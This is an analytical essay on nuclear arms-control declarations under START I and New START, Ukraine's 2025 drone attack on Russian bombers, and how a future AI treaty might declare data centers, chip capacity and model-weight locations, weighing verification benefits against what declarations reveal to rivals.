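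START I also let each side ask the other to display some of its road-mobile launchers. The owner had to open the shelter roofs in the chosen restricted areas and bring the launchers at least halfway out, so that satellites could count them. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. The other side therefore knew where those launchers were for at least six hours, and a land-based missile can fly between the two countries in about half an hour. The negotiators limited this exposure by restricting each request to one missile base and to areas holding no more than 10 percent of the country's road-mobile launchers. Each side could make seven requests a year for displays of all kinds, with no more than two at any one base. An attack during a display would have caught at most a tenth of the road-mobile launchers, and it would have alerted the owner,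 who still had the others.

The same trade-off shaped the rules on concealment. START I prohibited hiding weapons from the satellites used to check compliance, but it exempted ordinary cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas, so a crew in the field could put a net over its truck without breaking the treaty. New START kept the exemption for bases, on the ground that a ban would disrupt normal operations.

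### Scattering the force in a crisis

A mobile launcher is protected only if it has left its base before the attack. START I therefore allowed an "operational dispersal", in which a country could scatter its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers and stop most of its reporting. The *Agreed Statements*, an annex to the treaty, reserved this for a crisis in which a country thought it necessary "to ensure the survivability of its strategic forces". The two sides expected dispersals to be rare but set no limit on how often they could happen, how long they could last or how many weapons they could involve.

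A country that dispersed its forces sent a notice giving the date and time the dispersal began. From then on it could withhold the usual notifications, refuse inspections and requests to display its weapons, and stop destroying weapons that the treaty required it to eliminate. The parties had agreed that these provisions could endanger the forces' survival or reveal militarily significant information. Road-mobile launchers could leave their deployment areas, so the other side could no longer use the mapped boundaries of those areas to decide where to search.

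A country that scattered its forces could suspend reporting and inspections, but it still had to announce missile tests, since its opponent might mistake an unannounced launch for an attack. Monitors could also stay at the factories that made mobile missiles. The other country gained the same right to suspend its own reporting and inspections, even if it didn't scatter its forces.

When the crisis passed, the dispersing country declared the end of the operation. Its road-mobile launchers had to be back in their deployment areas or on their way to another declared site, and its bombers had to be home unless the two governments discussed an exception. Notifications resumed within three days of the declared end, and inspections resumed four days after it. The country then had to supply the information it had withheld, and for 30 days its opponent could make up to two extra requests for displays.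 If the dispersing country had stopped destroying weapons, its count stayed at its level when the dispersal began, so it could not claim to have eliminated missiles while inspections were suspended.

The parties treated dispersal in a real emergency separately from dispersal for a training exercise. An exercise dispersal could last no more than 30 days, and a country could hold no more than two in any two calendar years. If the other side had already chosen a base for certain inspections, the country could not start an exercise there until the visit was over, so it could not use one to empty the base before the inspectors arrived. Road-mobile launchers also had less freedom in an exercise than in a real emergency, because they had to stay inside their deployment areas.

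Operational dispersal does not help against a surprise attack, which would catch most of the launchers at their declared homes. It may also look like preparation to use the forces rather than protect them, which could frighten the opponent into acting first. Giving notice at the start of a dispersal reduced that danger but did not remove it. New START had no article on dispersal and had less need of one, because deployed mobile launchers could already go anywhere. It did require a government that thought its actions might look ambiguous, such as raising the readiness of its forces, to take steps to reassure the other side, for example by explaining its plans in advance.

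Suspending reports protects a truck-mounted missile because the truck can move, so its last reported location soon becomes useless. Suspension would protect a data center much less, because the other side would still have the address even if the government stopped sending updates about the equipment inside.

### Submarines and bombers

The declarations gave each submarine's home port but not its position at sea. The treaties required both countries to base their submarines on their own territory but let them sail elsewhere. An attacker would have no realistic chance of destroying a submarine at sea by barraging its patrol area. If the submarine patrolled 1 million square kilometers of ocean and one warhead could destroy it from up to 5 kilometers away, the attacker would need about 12,700 warheads to cover the area.

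A submarine in port is as exposed as a truck-mounted missile in its shelter, and destroying one eliminates many warheads. The force survives because some submarines are always at sea. If a country has 12 submarines with 80 warheads each and keeps four at sea, an attacker that destroys every submarine in port still faces 320 warheads. Those warheads also help deter an attack on the country's missile silos, since destroying the silos would not prevent retaliation.

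Submarines could hide at sea, where they were hard to attack, but START I banned underground facilities that they could enter, because a country could have used such facilities to get around the inspections that counted warheads. The Soviet Union had begun building three underground structures near submarine bases or inlets on the Kola Peninsula and the Pacific coast. In the *Agreed Statements*, it promised not to make any of the three accessible to vessels of any size.

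Bombers had the weakest protection. They stood at declared air bases, in the open or in shelters much weaker than silos, and could survive only by taking off before an attack or moving to another airfield. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in 2025 showed how vulnerable they are on the ground. START I also let one side ask the other to bring nearly all the bombers at a chosen base into the open. The two countries could accept this risk partly because neither depended on bombers alone. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* also describes bombers as stabilizing, because they are too slow to be well suited to a surprise first strike.

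### Whether better sensors are removing the protection

Mobile missiles and submarines are safe only while the other side cannot find them, and sensors have improved since 1991. An attacker might be able to follow the launchers, instead of barraging the countryside, by combining more frequent satellite passes, radar that works at night and through cloud, drones, and software that searches images quickly. Better underwater sensors might also let an attacker track submarines.

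How much this matters for a truck depends on the time since someone last saw it. If it travels at speed *v* for a time *t*, it can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of the sighting. If one warhead disables launchers within a radius *R*, the number needed to cover that circle is at least

(*vt* / *R*)²

For a truck moving at 30 kilometers an hour and a radius of 5 kilometers, the results are:

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest distance traveled | Warheads needed |
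|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 9 |
| 1 hour | 30 km | 36 |
| 3 hours | 90 km | 324 |

A satellite that returns every three hours is therefore of little use for targeting the truck, but one that returns every 10 minutes could be very dangerous. The warhead's flight adds to the delay, so even an attacker that saw the truck at the moment of firing would have information about half an hour old on impact. It would need nine warheads unless it could redirect them in flight or the truck had stopped. Roads help the attacker because they limit the truck to only some of the points in the circle.

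Launcher crews can respond by parking under trees or in tunnels, deploying decoys and jamming radar. New START prohibited interference with the satellites that each side used to check compliance, but that ban expired with the treaty.

The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 launchers in the field and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, about 10 survive. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts. If the chance rises to 99 percent per launcher, the attacker destroys all 100 in about 37 percent of attempts. Assuming independence favors the defender, since a new sensor that exposes one launcher may expose all of them. The dispute is therefore partly about how many surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and nobody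 can settle that by testing sensors.

If the pessimists are right, mobile missiles have become less safe whether or not their owners declared them. The declarations gave the launchers' home bases but not their positions in the field. That uncertainty protected the launchers, and better sensors could reduce it. An AI data center never had this protection because it does not move.

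## Whether declaring a site has led to attacks on it

Neither the United States nor Russia ever attacked a site that the other had declared under the START treaties. Ukraine, which was not a party to New START, attacked several Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 and destroyed bombers that counted toward the treaty's limits. Within days, commentators blamed the treaty for leaving those bombers exposed.

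A declaration contributes to an attack only if the attacker learns something new from it and uses that information. What the owner does afterwards is also evidence of whether this happened, because a government that believes its declarations helped the attacker has a strong reason to stop making them.

### Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases

The Security Service of Ukraine spent about 18 months preparing the attack, which it called Operation Spiderweb. The Insider reports that more than 100 drones emerged almost simultaneously from containers on trucks inside Russia. They were small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Because trucks had carried the drones most of the way, Ukraine could strike Belaya, a base in Siberia more than 4,300 kilometers from its border.

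The security service named three other targets: Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo Severny in central Russia. It said it had hit 41 aircraft, including Tu-95MS and Tu-22M3 bombers and an A-50 radar plane, according to OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation. Day 1196 of the war* (2025).

Independent estimates of the damage are much lower than Ukraine's. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), which relies on foreign officials' statements and analysts' study of images, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 cargo plane, all at Belaya and Olenya. A radar satellite image taken two days after the attack, which Janes published, shows four of the Tu-95MS bombers and the An-12 destroyed at Olenya. American officials told Reuters that Ukraine had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according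 to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Some of the gap arose because news outlets reported Ukraine's claim of 41 aircraft hit as 41 destroyed, but the American count of hits is still about half of Ukraine's.

The loss was serious for the Russian air force but minor for Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, cites estimates that Russia began 2025 with 47 to 58 Tu-95MS bombers and 13 to 15 Tu-160s, the two types that New START limited. The seven aircraft Ukraine destroyed were therefore about 10 to 12 percent of the bombers under the treaty. They were only 1 to 2 percent of Russia's missiles and aircraft for delivering nuclear weapons, because bombers made up 12 to 13 percent of that total. But replacing them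 would take at least seven years, because Russia no longer makes the Tu-95MS and builds about one strategic bomber a year.

### Whether New START kept the bombers in the open

Michael Flynn, a retired general and Donald Trump's first national security adviser, made the best-known version of the charge against the treaty when he wrote on X that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations". Two days after the attack, bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) also said that New START obliged Russia to keep the aircraft where satellites could see them.

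The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* did not require either country to keep its bombers in the open. Article IV required each side to base its deployed heavy bombers at air bases, but it did not forbid keeping them in hangars. Article X banned concealment that impeded verification by satellites and other national technical means, but its second paragraph exempted "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms", a category that includes bombers.

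Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, reads the treaty the same way. He says in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) that the treaty did not restrict keeping aircraft under environmental shelter, including in hangars. As far as he knows, a side had to display a bomber in the open only when it wanted to show that it had eliminated that aircraft.

Starchak agrees that hangars were allowed but adds that they must not hinder the counting of aircraft. This condition would matter for a concrete bunker built to stop drones. A hangar that keeps snow off the wings is plainly an environmental shelter, but the other side might have argued that a bunker was not. Even then, the ban would have applied only if the bunker impeded verification. Russia could have answered that objection by marking the bunker on the base diagram, which already had to show shelters and hangars,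 and by letting inspectors look inside.

New START did not cover the Tu-22M3, although the bne IntelliNews article also counted it among the treaty's aircraft. Article III names only the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 as Russian heavy bombers. Four of the eleven bombers that Ukraine probably destroyed were Tu-22M3s, and Russia had left them in the open too. If Russia had parked its bombers outdoors because of the treaty, it would probably have treated the Tu-22M3s differently.

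The EurAsian Times' *“Sitting Ducks” For Ukraine!* makes a weaker version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. It concedes that New START did not explicitly require parking bombers in the open but argues that the treaty's verification rules made this the usual practice. It cites a requirement to photograph bombers without covers, but that rule applied only to the reference pictures of each type and did not affect where aircraft were parked on other days. Still, a government that expects satellites to count its bombers might find it simpler to leave them outside, and the United States often does this with its own.

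Russia's failure to build hangars for its bombers suggests that any habit of leaving them in the open for American monitoring does little to explain why they were exposed. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile tests. But for more than two years it refused American inspections and had less reason than before to make American monitoring easy. Ukrainian drones had already damaged at least two Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 base in 2022, and Russian military leaders had begun to discuss shelters, but by June 2025 Russia had built none for the bombers.

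Starchak attributes the delay in building shelters mainly to an assumption that nobody would dare attack nuclear bombers, because Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. Officers also worried that hangars would slow takeoff in an emergency and limit the bombers to bases that had them. The arms industry was slow to develop anything new, even after politicians had decided on it. The defense minister, Andrei Belousov, promised shelters in July 2024, and a few days before the attack he saw a model of one for the Tu-160, a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

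### The rule that did bring bombers outside

START I contained a rule like the one Flynn described. One side could ask the other to display the bombers at a chosen base in the open, though each display lasted only a few hours. Under Article XII of the treaty text published by the US State Department, the owner could leave out aircraft that it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations, but it had to list them within 12 hours.

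Bomber displays had the same timing as displays of truck-mounted missiles, and each lasted between 6 and 18 hours. The other side could make two ordinary requests a year for a given air base, so these requests could keep its bombers outside for at most 36 hours, or less than half a percent of the year. The other side could also ask for one extra display after a major bomber exercise, and up to two after an emergency dispersal of forces. At other times the owner could use hangars, because START I had the same exemption for environmental shelters as New START.

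In one respect, the rule exposed bombers more than mobile missiles. A request to display truck-mounted missiles could cover at most a tenth of the country's launchers, but a request for bombers covered a whole base. If a country split its bombers evenly between two bases, one request would put about half of them in the open.

The negotiators kept outsiders from learning when an open display would happen. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* lists requests for open display, and the replies identifying aircraft that could not be moved, among the notices that neither side could publish. A third country would have had to discover the display on its own, but the government that made the request had chosen the base and knew within 12 hours when the aircraft would appear. The display rule therefore created a real but brief risk from the treaty partner.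 The rule had lapsed more than 15 years before Ukraine's attack, and New START's articles contain no equivalent.

### What Ukraine needed to know

For many years Russia kept most of its strategic bombers at two airfields, Engels-2 in the southwest and Ukrainka in the Far East, so both must have been in the New START database. Ukraine first attacked Engels-2 in 2022, and in March 2025 it struck a warehouse there that held cruise missiles.

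Starchak says that the Russian command then moved some of the bombers to Belaya and Olenya, which Ukraine attacked in June 2025. If so, the move came about two years after Russia suspended New START. By then Russia had stopped sending the reports of bomber visits that the treaty required. Even if Russia listed both bases in earlier declarations, no one could have used those declarations to tell which bombers would be there at the time of the attack.

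The need for long runways narrowed an enemy's search for Russia's strategic bombers more than the treaty did. Russia has about 100 military airfields, but only about a quarter have the 3,000 meters of runway the bombers require, and Starchak counts just four as suitable for basing them permanently. An enemy could measure the runways on satellite images and watch the airfields where they were long enough. This limited what Russia could gain by moving the bombers, even in secret.

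Ukraine had no right to New START data, and the treaty's secrecy rules kept the coordinates and diagrams from the public. Some Ukrainian officials may have seen Russian declarations under START I, but that treaty expired in 2009. The United States could have secretly given Ukraine the newer data. According to bne IntelliNews, Kyiv did not tell Washington about the attack in advance, which makes it less likely that the United States helped with the targets but does not rule out that it had shared data earlier.

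Podvig's account in Meduza suggests that Ukraine did not need such help. The drone pilots reportedly chose their targets directly, and he says a person with binoculars on a nearby hill could have confirmed that the aircraft were there. Commercial satellites offered another way to check. The difficult part was getting more than 100 drones into Russia and close to the bases without being caught. According to some reports, a truck carrying drones toward Ukrainka, a long-standing bomber base, caught fire before it arrived. If so, the base escaped attack because of an accident, even though Ukraine knew where it was.

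Ukraine's choice of targets is further evidence that it was not working from the treaty's lists. Podvig notes that it concentrated on the bombers taking part in attacks on its territory. In one video of the attack, described by Janes, a drone flies beneath a cruise missile already mounted under a bomber's wing. Russia reportedly had not used its Tu-160s against Ukraine. Podvig thinks Ukraine left them alone and found no evidence that any were destroyed, although Liang reports that Ukraine claimed to have attacked some. The treaty's list included the Tu-160 but not the Tu-22M3, and Ukraine probably destroyed four Tu-22M3s.

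### What happened to the declarations

Russia suspended New START more than two years before Operation Spiderweb, so the attack cannot explain the decision. Ukraine's earlier drone attacks may have contributed, since they had damaged bombers at Engels-2 the year before the suspension. But Putin's stated objection was to inspectors rather than to the lists.

After June 2025, Russia protected its aircraft mainly by moving them. The Insider reports that most of the remaining bombers went to bases in the Far East and that some must now fly up to 10,000 extra kilometers on a combat mission, which wears out old aircraft faster. Russia also built aircraft shelters. Euromaidan Press, citing the Institute for the Study of War, reports that satellite images show new concrete structures at Khalino in the Kursk region and Saky in occupied Crimea. Neither was among the four bases Ukraine had named as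 targets.

Starchak warned that measures to protect the force might break New START's verification rules, and that Russia might replace its lost bombers with other nuclear weapons while no inspections were taking place. Others expected the Kremlin to lose interest in renewing the treaty. Putin later offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, which suggests that the attack had not turned Moscow against the limits, but his offer would not have restored the inspections or the data exchange.

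### Knowing the address and knowing the inside

These bombers were standing in the open, so an attacker could destroy them without knowing anything about the inside of a building. An attacker who has the address of a bunker or a guarded building may still need to know how thick the roof is, where the power enters, or which room holds the important equipment. A declaration of location need not reveal any of this, but an inspector may see some of it during a visit.

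Russia had recently revealed such details about its missile bases by accident. Liang describes an investigation by the German magazine Der Spiegel and the Danish outlet Danwatch, published four days before the drone attack. The journalists studied 2 million documents from the Russian defense ministry's public procurement website and found blueprints of missile silos and bunkers. The ministry had opened a separate portal for sensitive documents in 2020, but contractors were still sending some through the public site as late as September 2024.

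Unlike the START diagrams, a blueprint can show how a structure is built and where it is weak. In this case the more dangerous information leaked through ordinary contracting, so keeping the treaty's lists secret would not have prevented it. The same could happen at any site, declared or not, that outside firms build and supply.

Operation Spiderweb provides little evidence about the risk from inspectors, because American inspections in Russia had stopped in 2020. Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow would be a better test. Iran had declared both to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had worked inside them before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. Those attacks show that declaring a site and admitting inspectors does not protect it. Showing that either one helped the attackers would require evidence that they obtained information from Iran's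 declarations or the agency's visits that their own intelligence services did not already have.

### What attacks on declared sites cannot prove

Even several attacks on declared sites would not show that declaring a site makes an attack more likely. Suppose a country declares 150 of its 200 similar sites, and an enemy later attacks three declared sites and one undeclared site. The enemy has attacked 2 percent of each group, so declaring the sites made no difference, even though three-quarters of the targets were declared.

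Nobody can observe what would have happened to a declared site if its owner had kept silent. The war in Ukraine allows only a rough comparison, between targets that New START covered and targets that it did not. Ukraine destroyed Tu-95MS bombers, which the treaty covered, and Tu-22M3 bombers, which it did not. Earlier, in May 2024, Ukraine sent drones against Russian missile-warning radars, which were also outside the treaty because it limited offensive weapons.

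Russia also declared its silos and submarine bases, and their positions are well known. Starchak warns that similar operations could target missiles and docked submarines. Podvig asks what Ukraine would gain on the battlefield by attacking them. The bombers were worth attacking because they were launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, which suggests that Ukraine's choice depended more on how Russia was using a weapon than on whether Russia had declared it.

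Many declared sites have never been attacked, but this does not prove that declaring a site is safe. Governments may agree to declare mainly the sites that their rivals have already found and leave out the ones that depend on secrecy. Countries that sign such treaties may also already have been less likely to fight each other.

Fear of nuclear retaliation may also have protected the START sites, but it did not protect Russia's bombers. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked them, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Starchak thinks this was possible because Russia had used the bombers in a conventional war, which made them legitimate targets for Kyiv. A site that serves both a country's nuclear deterrent and its current war may therefore be less safe than one that serves only the deterrent.

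## What an AI treaty would declare, and how much of it is already known

No treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI data centers or the places where it keeps model weights. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI whose stated purpose is only "to exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' announcements. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover methods of testing AI.

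Little has visibly happened since. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. In December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

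The incident channel would reveal much less than a list of sites. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US or China might send a notice if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. The notice would have to describe the break-in, but not the building where the agent was running. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The plans for declaring AI sites therefore come from researchers, not negotiators.

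### The main proposals

The most detailed plan is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty meant to stop every country from building an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Three research reports examine how states could check compliance with a wider range of agreements: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative).

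| Proposal | What states would report or open to checking | Size of site or activity |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are, how many there are, and what work they do | Possibly sites of about 5,000 chips |
| Baker and colleagues | What large groups of chips do, including the models, data and code | Thousands of chips for several months |
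| Harack and colleagues | AI development and use in data centers | Small data centers as well as large ones |

The draft treaty would create an international agency and give each state 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into facilities it had declared to the agency and to submit a register of those chips. The state would then update the register at least every 90 days, about twice as often as the START parties updated their data, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

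An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would apply to many small companies and university laboratories. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Chips in different buildings would count as one group if they had a fast enough connection or worked together on the same task.

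The threshold is this low because the draft also bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires states to report runs of more than 10²². Suppose an H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is half its maximum speed in a format that many developers use for training. Sixteen of them perform

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, someone with a group of chips just small enough to stay off the register could reach 10²² operations, the point at which a run should be reported, in about a week. Reaching 10²⁴, the point at which runs are banned, would take about two years.

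Baker and colleagues focus on much larger projects. A developer using 5,000 H100s for 90 days at the same speed would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 times the draft's limit. They chose this scope so that states could oversee the most advanced AI without intruding on smaller users. Their approach would need a far shorter list of sites, but it would not cover a lot of the training that the draft prohibits.

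The size below which a treaty can ignore a site depends partly on whether developers can train one model across many sites at once. If a treaty covered only sites with at least 5,000 chips, a government could hide 100,000 chips by dividing them among 21 sites with fewer than 4,800 each. Under the draft's threshold, it would need at least 6,250 sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to spread out its training this way, even though developers with nothing to hide prefer a few large data centers. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which spreading out barely reduces efficiency, and conclude that rules on AI development must cover small data centers too.

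Scher and Thiergart propose concentrating on chips rather than buildings, because secret data centers may be hard to find. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, follow them to their destinations, and notice if any went missing. The method works less well for chips already sold, since someone would first have to find them.

### Who would receive the list

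The START parties sent their declarations to each other. Under the draft treaty, states would send the register to the new agency, and it is not clear how much of it their rivals would see. The draft forbids the agency to share information about a declared training run unless the run breaks the treaty. The article on the register has no such rule, although another article requires the agency to protect state and commercial secrets.

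The United States and China would both have permanent seats on the agency's 15-member Executive Council, which would approve surprise inspections and help settle disputes. In a dispute, the Council would have to provide "appropriate information in its possession". An American or Chinese official could therefore learn about some of the other country's sites without receiving the whole register. Some of the agency's inspectors might also pass on what they learned to their own governments.

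The draft would also allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in a country that was violating the treaty. The START treaties gave neither side any such right. This difference matters to a state deciding whether to declare its sites, because the state would be telling an international body where its chips were while accepting that other members might have legal grounds to destroy them.

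Baker and colleagues use "declared" for anything a state reports about itself. They prefer that states report through technology that lets others check a claim without seeing the sensitive material behind it. The secrets they most want to protect are models, data and code. A data center's address is less sensitive than these, and inspectors would need it to visit.

The governments that signed START owned the weapons they declared, but most AI data centers belong to companies, so a government would need domestic reporting rules before it could fill in an international register. It could require owners to report their chips, check those reports against chip suppliers' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centers. Triolo similarly says that both countries would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents before setting up the incident channel. Reporting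 rules for data centers would create a national list of sites before any rival received a copy, and a spy or a careless official could leak that list.

### Four things a state could declare

A declaration could cover the site, its computing capacity, its operator and users, and whether it holds usable model weights. A treaty might need only some of these, depending on what it limits.

Inspectors need to know where a data center is so that they can visit it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips there and install cameras to check that none are removed. They also describe a method that would not require a visit, in which a chip replies to signals from servers around the world. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, a chip must be within 300 kilometers of a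 server if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less. This method might reveal only the chip's general location. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also make it appear to be somewhere else, and today's chips may not be secure enough to prevent that.

Inspectors need to know a site's capacity to work out how much computing it could do, and therefore how much they have to account for. A site running 10,000 H100s for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, each chip-hour provides about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so a banned run of 10²⁴ operations needs roughly 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 percent of the total. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of the site's work, a banned run could still fit in the remaining 5 percent. An error of a few hundred chips in the declared capacity would use up much of the inspectors' margin for error.

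The connections between chips matter because training usually moves far more data than answering questions does. If a model has 100 billion numbers stored in two bytes each, two groups of chips exchanging a full set of updates must send 200 gigabytes. This takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which the draft treats separate machines as one group. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but a slow connection still makes training harder, while it can easily carry text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to let a group of chips run models but not join a large training run elsewhere.

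For most limits on computing power, the only standing facts a state has to declare are therefore each data center's location and capacity. Inspectors also need evidence of how the chips have been used, but may not need the customer's name. A prohibited run that used 280,000 chip-hours breaks the treaty regardless of who rented the chips.

A data center's operator and users matter when a rule treats some users differently from others. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese organizations can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Nobody could enforce such a rule knowing only a data center's address and chip count. A treaty that banned military training runs but allowed commercial ones would have the same problem. Inspectors who wanted to interview staff would also need to know who employed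 them.

The location of a model's weights matters most for rules about how the model is used after training. To monitor everything a model does, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center, then monitoring it closely. An agreement could allow several such data centers, but each would have to be declared. Other states would then know exactly where to find the model, a disclosure that a limit on training would not require.

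A register of chips might miss some of the places where a developer keeps a model's weights. If a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a copy needs one terabyte and fits on an ordinary drive. A company could keep a backup in an office or a bank vault that contains no AI chips. Anyone who obtained the backup would need chips to run the model, but could use chips somewhere else.

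Verification can also create new places where model weights are stored. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require a state to give the agency copies of a monitored model on request, both during training and when it was finished. Because the draft limits training, these models would be much less capable than today's best. If a treaty allowed more powerful models, the same provision would make the agency's computers among the most attractive targets for a thief.

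### Measuring what a declaration adds

Marginal information is what a declaration tells an opponent beyond what it already knows or could cheaply learn. A simple way to estimate the benefit to an opponent is

(1 − *p*) × the smaller of *v* and *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the opponent already knows the fact, *v* is the value to the opponent of knowing it, and *c* is what the opponent would have to spend to find it. If finding the fact would cost less than it is worth, the declaration only saves the opponent that expense. If it would cost more, the opponent would not have searched, so it gains the fact's full value from the declaration.

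Suppose the address of a huge campus and the address of a hidden backup are each worth 100 units of effort to an attacker. There is a 99 percent chance that the attacker already knows where the campus is, and finding it would otherwise take 1 unit. Declaring the campus therefore saves the attacker an average of 0.01 × 1, or 0.01 units. There is only a 5 percent chance that the attacker already knows where the backup is, and finding it would otherwise take 80 units, so declaring it saves the attacker an average of 0.95 × 80, or 76 units.

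Nobody could calculate exactly how much declaring a real site would reveal, because intelligence services conceal what they already know. A government could get a rough idea by asking a team with no inside knowledge to find its data centers from public records and commercial satellite images. The sites the team finds would be fairly safe to declare. A rival with spies might also know about sites the team misses, so the test would tend to overstate how much a declaration reveals.

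A declaration can also help a thief by confirming a suspicion. A thief who has narrowed the location of a backup to 20 equally likely buildings would have to investigate about ten on average before finding the right one, and each attempt would risk exposing the operation. A declaration would identify the building immediately. Khrushchev objected to this kind of confirmation in 1955.

### What outsiders can already see

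AI chips use so much electricity that large groups of them are hard to hide. We assume that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Number of H100s | Power needed | Likely visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | Could fit in an ordinary server room |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | An intelligence service could probably find it |
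| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Hard to hide, and often public knowledge |

The 5,000-chip sites that worry Scher and Thiergart would need about 7 megawatts, which puts them between the sites an intelligence service could probably find and those it might miss. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a site that used them to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s would be harder to spot than the table suggests.

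A very large data center can usually be detected before it opens. The builder needs land, permits, power lines and often a new substation, and may announce the project to attract customers or investors. Satellites can photograph the site throughout construction. Epoch AI, a research group, finds and measures large data centers using satellite images and permits, so this does not require a spy agency.

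Estimating the capacity of a site is harder than finding it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it often stands on the roof or beside the building, where an analyst can count the units and estimate how much power the site was built to use. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 83,000 chips if each needs 1.2 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, but only 50,000 if each needs 2 kilowatts. The number could be lower if some of the cooling units are spares or the owner has not filled the building yet. Computing power is even harder to estimate than the number of chips, because different types of chip vary greatly in speed.

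For the largest campuses, declaring the capacity would probably reveal more than declaring the address. A precise capacity figure would help an inspector account for the last few percent of a site's work. It would help a saboteur much less, since disabling a 100-megawatt campus would not require knowing whether it held 50,000 chips or 80,000. It might also interest a military planner trying to work out how far ahead a rival was.

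Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat images and public records as a supplement to verification because they are less reliable than the other methods. Harack and colleagues think a state can use its own monitoring to follow a rival's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot count on learning the details of its computations. This is a serious limitation for an inspector, but it matters less to an attacker who only wants to find the building. The weakness of satellites for verification therefore does not mean that secrecy would protect a large data center.

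The draft treaty would make large sites even harder to hide. It forbids deliberate concealment that impedes another member's monitoring, much as START did. But it defines national technical means to include "cyber" capabilities, and it forbids interfering with them when states use them lawfully. Governments would have to settle whether breaking into a data center's network could count as monitoring. If it could, members might have less freedom to defend their own networks.

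### What a declaration would still reveal

The case for secrecy is strongest for small sites. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, lowering the threshold makes violations easier to detect but also makes the declaring state more open, because it must list sites that its rivals might never have found. Most of the list might already be public if the threshold were 100,000 chips, but a threshold of 16 would add server rooms that look like any other part of an office.

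Some of those rooms would be on military bases or in intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues assume that such institutions will use AI for sensitive work and that future treaties might have to cover it. The draft lets the agency adapt its checks to a site's importance for national security, but it requires states to declare every group of chips above the threshold. An entry on the register could reveal that a particular base had acquired an AI system, and changes between updates could reveal how quickly the system was growing. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites when possible, which would reduce what inspectors could see by accident but would not help when the AI equipment itself was sensitive.

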